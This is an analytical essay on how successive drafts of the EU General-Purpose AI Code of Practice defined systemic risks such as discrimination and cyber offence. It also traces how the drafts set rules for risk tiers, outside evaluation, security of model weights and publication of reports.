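In the second draft, the chairs answered their question about criteria. The text from the European Commission lists the considerations they had used. Some came from the Act's definition. Others concerned whether the harm develops quickly, cascades through society, or is hard to reverse, and whether a few people or events can have a large effect. The rest were practical. International frameworks had to recognise the risk, providers had to be able to assess it, and someone had to have shown that assessing it was possible.

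These criteria favour sudden disasters over the gradual harms that dominate the literature review. The practical criteria also favour risks that companies already test for, although work by scientists or other organisations could satisfy them too. Discrimination fits them well because researchers have tested models for bias for years, and the chairs kept it on the list.

The drafters reduced the six types of systemic risk to five by moving automated AI research into a broader category, "loss of human oversight". They also explained that capabilities are not risks in themselves, which addressed Hugging Face's objection. The entry on discrimination now covered harm from a model's own tendencies and excluded deliberate misuse, but it kept the words "large-scale" and "illegal".

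The draft put child abuse material, intimate imagery, privacy, surveillance, major accidents and other large-scale harms on a second list. Signatories had to consider these risks but did not have to treat them as systemic. The AI Office cautioned that the lists might belong in its own guidelines, since the definition of systemic risk has to mean the same for every provider, including those that do not sign.

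### Discrimination leaves the main list

By the third draft, in March 2025, Peukert, Castets-Renard and the other chairs had received 336 submissions on the second. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that the third draft moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to the optional one, where it joined privacy, child abuse material, intimate imagery and harm to the environment. The four remaining compulsory risks were cyber offence, weapons risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy based mainly on the third draft, covers the same four.

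| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named, as loss of human oversight | Named | Named |
| Automated AI research | Named | Part of loss of human oversight | No separate entry | No separate entry |
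| Manipulation | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Discrimination | Named | Named | Optional | Only through fundamental rights |
| Privacy | Suggested | To be considered | Optional | Only through fundamental rights |
| Child abuse material and intimate imagery | Open question | To be considered | Optional | Only through the broad types of risk |

Providers had to define what level of risk was unacceptable for each compulsory item. They had to include an optional item only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the provider had selected and had no duty to look for others.

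The chairs' stated reason was that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws" (quoted in CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark*, 2025). They mentioned the Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

CDT replied that each of these leaves large gaps. Most of the AI Act's other duties apply only to certain kinds of finished systems. A company that builds a recruitment tool has to manage the risk of discrimination, but the model's provider did not have to show that company how it had checked the training data for bias. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act covers only designated "gatekeepers" and requires no assessment of fundamental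 rights. Data protection law applies to some models, but regulators have to decide which ones case by case.

The chairs' reason has since weakened. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Those duties are the main rules in the Act that were supposed to deal with discrimination instead.

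CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter to Commissioner Virkkunen from civil society groups and academics, answers further arguments for the change. The chairs had argued in their explainer that compliance would be easier if the Code built on safety policies that many companies already had. The signatories replied that all but one of those policies failed to meaningfully address human rights and child abuse material. Another argument was that these harms arise in finished products. The signatories answered that training and fine-tuning also cause them, and that the Act gives model providers their own duties.

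The remaining argument for the change, and the best one, was that a systemic risk must result from high-impact capabilities. The signatories called this a misreading and cited a letter from legislators who had negotiated the Act. But the condition is in the Act's text, whatever the negotiators intended, and Hacker and colleagues reluctantly read it in much the same way.

But it does not justify leaving out discrimination altogether. CDT cited research finding that larger models processed African-American English better but also showed more prejudice against its speakers. If bias grows with capability in this way, it can meet the condition.

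The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both work on the safety of advanced AI, signed the letter alongside rights groups. Hugging Face was dissatisfied for a different reason, complaining in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft enshrined two of the most problematic categories of risk.

### The final list and its critics

The final chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept the four risks from the third draft. ALLAI (2025) explains that a provider must also list possible risks from five broad types. These types match the protected interests in the Act's definition, which include fundamental rights. Discrimination can therefore count as a systemic risk again if the provider finds that it meets the conditions in that definition.

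Hacker and colleagues call the result a compromise with a "significant gap". They doubt that providers or the AI Office will pay much attention to discrimination, false information or environmental harm when the Code focuses so clearly on the four named risks. Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar imbalance for AI agents, with the Code demanding extensive measures against misuse while the Act does too little to ensure that agents' decisions are fair.

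Hacker and colleagues put much of the blame on the Act. Because it ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, an older model can drop out of the category when a better one appears, even though its uses and dangers have not changed. They also point to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced large numbers of non-consensual intimate images on the social network X. Much weaker image models can also "undress" people in photographs, so it is doubtful whether this harm is specific to advanced models, even when it reaches millions of users.

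One proposal is to define systemic risk by the harm alone and then decide separately which models the extra duties should apply to, for instance by compute or company size. That would require amending the AI Act.

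## How providers were to assess, reduce and report systemic risks

Once a provider had its list of systemic risks, it had to find out how serious they were, reduce them and decide whether to release the model. Measures 7 to 14 of the draft set out this work in steps, each of which depends on the one before. Measures 15 to 22 add checks by the provider's board, outside experts, the AI Office and the public.

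### From the framework to the decision

Under Measure 7, a provider writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk across all its models. The framework commits the provider to the following steps:

1. Identify the risks that matter for the model (Measure 8).
2. Work out the pathways by which the model could cause each harm and how probable they are. For every dangerous capability, tendency or other source of risk along the way, choose an indicator that would reveal it (Measure 9).
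3. Sort these sources of risk into tiers of severity. At least one tier must mark the point where the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. The provider also estimates when it will build a model that triggers the indicators.
4. Collect evidence, mainly by testing the model (Measure 10), at set points before, during and after training (Measure 11).
5. Match each tier or indicator to safeguards, both on the model's behaviour and against theft (Measure 12). The provider must admit where no adequate safeguard exists yet.
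6. Write up the results for each model in a Safety and Security Report (Measure 13).
7. Decide on that basis whether to continue, stop, or withdraw a model already in use (Measure 14).

Measure 10, the most detailed of these, requires evaluators to bring out as much of a model's ability as they can, because a model that fails a test when simply asked a question may pass with better prompts, extra training or software tools. Evaluators must test the model both in a typical product and in the set-up that makes it most dangerous, and spend some of their time looking for risks that nobody has listed.

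### An imagined model and the risk of cyberattacks

Suppose a company plans a model that writes software, and one of its risks is cyber offence. On one pathway, a criminal gang uses the model to find an unknown flaw in a power company's software, write code that exploits it, and take over the control room. The developer chooses two indicators: how many planted flaws the model can exploit, and how far it gets through a simulated attack without help. Its tiers might look like this:

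| Tier | What the tests find | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model explains known flaws | Training to refuse harmful requests |
| 2 | It exploits flaws when an expert guides it | Filters, monitoring of accounts, tighter control of the weights |
| 3, intolerable without safeguards | It breaks into a defended network alone | Access for vetted customers only, strongest protection against theft |

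During training, the company must test at regular milestones, and the draft suggests one at every four-fold increase in "effective compute", which usually means computation adjusted for better algorithms. If the first test comes at 10^25 operations and the algorithms stay the same, the next three come at 4 × 10^25, 1.6 × 10^26 and 6.4 × 10^26. If the company finds a method that makes training twice as efficient, doubling the operations is enough to reach the next milestone.

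Say the model reaches tier 2 at the third test. The company updates its draft report and tightens control of the weights. At the fourth test the model breaks into the simulated network on its own, which puts it in tier 3. The company adds the safeguards for that tier and tests again, because the report must give results both with and without them. If the safeguards work, it can release the model to vetted customers. It must then repeat the relevant tests at least every six months, or sooner after an important change, such as a new tool that lets the model plan longer attacks.

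If testers get past the safeguards, the provider's own conditions under Measure 14 should stop the release. But Sub-Measure 14.2 let the provider proceed, either with better safeguards or "through the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis". This weakened the meaning of "intolerable". Benefits matter, since a model that finds flaws also helps the people who repair them. However, the provider would do the analysis itself, and it earns the revenue from a release while other people suffer most of the damage from an attack.

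### Checks on the provider

Measure 17 required "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, for instance by the AI Office or other outside evaluators. After release, providers had to enable further independent testing, which could include giving researchers access and promising not to retaliate against them.

Under Measure 18, providers had to report serious incidents and near-misses to the AI Office and prepare their responses in advance. Under Measure 20, they had to estimate the computing power they would use before training began, and tell the office if this would put the model in the systemic-risk class. They also had to send the office each Safety and Security Report before the decision the report concerned, especially before a release. Measure 22 required them to publish their frameworks and reports, leaving out details that would increase the risk or reveal too many trade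 secrets.

The remaining measures concerned providers' internal organisation. Measure 15 made executives and the board responsible for systemic risk and required resources for the task. Measure 16 required a yearly review for the board of whether the framework was adequate and being followed. Measure 19 called for whistleblowing channels and protection for those who used them. Measure 21 required providers to keep evidence of their compliance for the AI Office.

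### Tiers and security levels

Measures 7 to 22 contain twenty boxes of open questions. The most important questions concern what the tiers are, which security standard applies, who counts as a qualified evaluator, and how anyone can monitor an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free to download.

The chairs asked whether a standard for tiers was emerging and whether "severity" was the right word, since risk also depends on probability. In the second draft, they switched to "risk tiers". Providers could define these by capabilities, harmful scenarios or expected harm, but had to justify where the unacceptable tier began and allow a margin for error. The tiers were to be comparable across companies "where possible". The draft did not specify how much risk was unacceptable, so two companies could still set different limits.

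The second draft was much more concrete on security. It named RAND SL3, the third of five security levels defined by the American research organisation RAND. A company at this level should be able to prevent the theft of unreleased weights by well-resourced criminals and its own employees, though not necessarily by a foreign intelligence service. The draft listed steps such as encrypting stored weights and checking the backgrounds of staff with access. The chairs explained that respondents had asked for concrete measures, and said they expected feedback on the chosen level.

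*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called the security rules overly prescriptive and recommended that the Code defer to technical standards. The third draft still required "at least" SL3. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), has each provider define its own security goal, which must cover non-state attackers and insiders.

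### Evaluators and open-weight models

The first draft included a question about what makes an outside evaluator appropriate in an industry that is still immature. The second draft gave four criteria: expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, adequate information security, and independence from the provider. Evaluators recognised by the AI Office would qualify automatically, and evaluators did not have to be based in the EU. If a provider searched in good faith and found no suitable evaluator, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

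Open-weight models are harder to monitor and control. A company that runs its model on its own servers can log requests, block users and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can run a copy privately and remove its safeguards. The chairs asked what monitoring was possible "without major side effects" for users.

The second draft suggested channels for anonymous reports, rewards for finding flaws, and searches of malware, software repositories and online forums for signs of the model. It also mentioned watermarks and other technical marks. Where such methods gave too little information, it required providers to use licence terms that made licensees share evidence about systemic risks. A possible target was for 50% of licensees to report useful evidence on the gravest risks.

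A licence that requires reports can work with a known business customer, but not with a criminal who downloads the weights. The other methods mostly detect harm after it has happened. The second draft also suggests releasing a model in closed form first, which is more promising because the company can still withdraw the model at that stage.

### What the explanation boxes record

Most of the second draft's Commitments on systemic risk end with a box headed "Explanation of changes". These boxes are the best evidence of how the feedback changed the draft, although the chairs wrote them and usually identified respondents only as "providers" or "stakeholders". They show which arguments persuaded the chairs, but not how many people made them.

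Sub-Measure 13.8 required providers to send the AI Office the same report they used internally. Some respondents called this onerous and said it would harm internal decisions. The chairs gave the example of a legal department that makes staff get approval before they research systemic risks, because anything they write might reach the regulator. In response, the second draft dropped the requirement and asked instead for a clear chain of reasoning from the evidence to the decision to release.

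The worry about candour is plausible, but the change means the AI Office can no longer assume that the company's managers saw the same evidence it did. It can still check whether the reasoning in a report is coherent. A rule against leaving out important internal findings would have solved much of this problem without requiring identical documents.

Providers also feared that sending reports before release would become a system of prior approval. The chairs moved the deadline to the day the model goes on the market and only encouraged providers to send the report two weeks earlier. When providers called publishing the reports too burdensome, the chairs let them instead publish model cards or system cards, which are shorter documents that companies usually release with a new model.

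Reporting near-misses also became optional. The chairs had noticed that Measure 18 covered only serious incidents while its Sub-Measure also covered near-misses, and they chose the narrower scope.

Other feedback made the draft more demanding. Respondents asked what "scientific rigour" meant, and the chairs answered with pages of detail on sample sizes, repeated tests and independent reproduction. For the most severe risks, providers would have to put roughly as much effort into drawing out a model's abilities as into their leading research projects outside safety. The industry paper objected to targets for engineering hours, arguing that they would lock in current methods when companies should be automating the work.

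### The dispute over outside testing

The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the AI Act does not provide for the external audits described in the first draft. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so a provider could argue that it could choose either.

The chairs reported that some respondents wanted stricter rules, while others wanted outside testing to be voluntary. Providers said there were too few good evaluators and that mandatory tests could become a licence to operate. The second draft therefore required outside assessment only when a provider lacked the expertise or information to assess a risk, or could not show that its model added nothing to the danger from models already on the market. Providers could still reject the assessors' conclusions if they recorded the disagreement.

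A survey dated the same day as the first draft supports those who wanted more outside testing. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, approached 303 experts and received answers from 76. The experts rated 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. These were among the results:

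| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk, lowest to highest of the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audit before release | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Risk committees, risk officers and similar structures | 59–79% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development | 51–78% |

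Almost two-thirds of the experts surveyed included outside audits among their ten preferred measures. Several also stressed the value of reporting near-misses, but the second draft made such reporting optional. In the survey, a regulator or standards body set the limits that would trigger a halt, whereas the Code let companies propose their own.

Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. The answers therefore don't address much of the providers' objection that there are too few evaluators. People from industry made up 17% of those approached but only 8% of respondents, so the sample probably leaned towards caution. Bommasani, a vice-chair for the transparency rules, was a co-author, though the paper states that the work began before his role in the Code and was unrelated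 to it. The survey is good evidence that experts value competent outside audits, but it can't show that there are enough competent auditors.

The third draft required outside assessment before release unless a model could be "deemed sufficiently safe". Observers disagreed about whether this was stricter. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, thought that safeguards had weakened since the first draft but that providers would now find it harder to avoid outside assessment. The German think tank cep, in its *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, saw severe restrictions on external audits and warned that these favoured dominant companies, which can more easily audit internally. LexisNexis (2025) also described the draft's rules on third-party evaluation as narrower, with a grace period until November 2025.

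Outside assessment was now the norm and no longer reserved for particular risks, so the Ada Lovelace Institute was right about the basic rule. But much depended on who decided that a model was "sufficiently safe". The Berlin think tank interface (2025) called the question "fiercely contested" and argued that stringent outside assessments were vital to protect citizens and give businesses confidence in AI.

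The final Code kept the requirement for outside evaluators, with two exemptions. A provider doesn't need them if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the Code's process, or if it has searched early and still can't appoint anyone qualified. The first exemption is sensible because it concentrates outside testing on models that can do something new. The second will matter less as more evaluators enter the market. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, asked for more detailed guidance on these evaluations and robust legal protection (a "safe harbour") for evaluators.

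### Release, publication and review in the later texts

| Rule | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release when the risk is too high | After better safeguards or a cost-benefit analysis | After safeguards bring the risk down | Decision informed by the provider's acceptance criteria | Decision based on the provider's acceptance criteria |
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing | For certain risks | Unless "sufficiently safe" | Unless similarly safe, or no qualified evaluator |
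| Publication | Framework and reports, with omissions | Framework, and reports or model cards | Information where necessary | Summaries where necessary |

The second draft dropped the cost-benefit route and only encouraged providers to consider benefits when they explained a release. The chairs' box on release decisions does not mention the deletion. From the third draft on, a provider compares the measured risk with criteria it set in advance. This is an improvement because a company can no longer declare a risk unacceptable and then release the model anyway for its benefits, although it can still choose lenient criteria.

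According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the final Code requires providers to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when publication is needed to reduce systemic risk. Models that are similarly safe to an existing one, or safer, are exempt. Outside researchers can therefore check much less than the first draft would have allowed. Partnership on AI wanted clearer rules on when these summaries should be published and what they should contain.

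The third draft also reduced the rules on whistleblowers to a promise not to retaliate and a yearly reminder about any AI Office mailbox. The second draft had spelled out the main duties under EU whistleblowing law, including a reply to each report within three months. cep warned that the change might cause important information about risks to emerge too late.

The first draft required companies to review the framework once a year, and the second every six months, which the industry paper said would divert safety staff into producing redundant documents. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, reports that the final Code requires a review at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework or the company's adherence to it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must also go through the full risk process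 before major deployment decisions, including significant updates to a model. CSET judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices".
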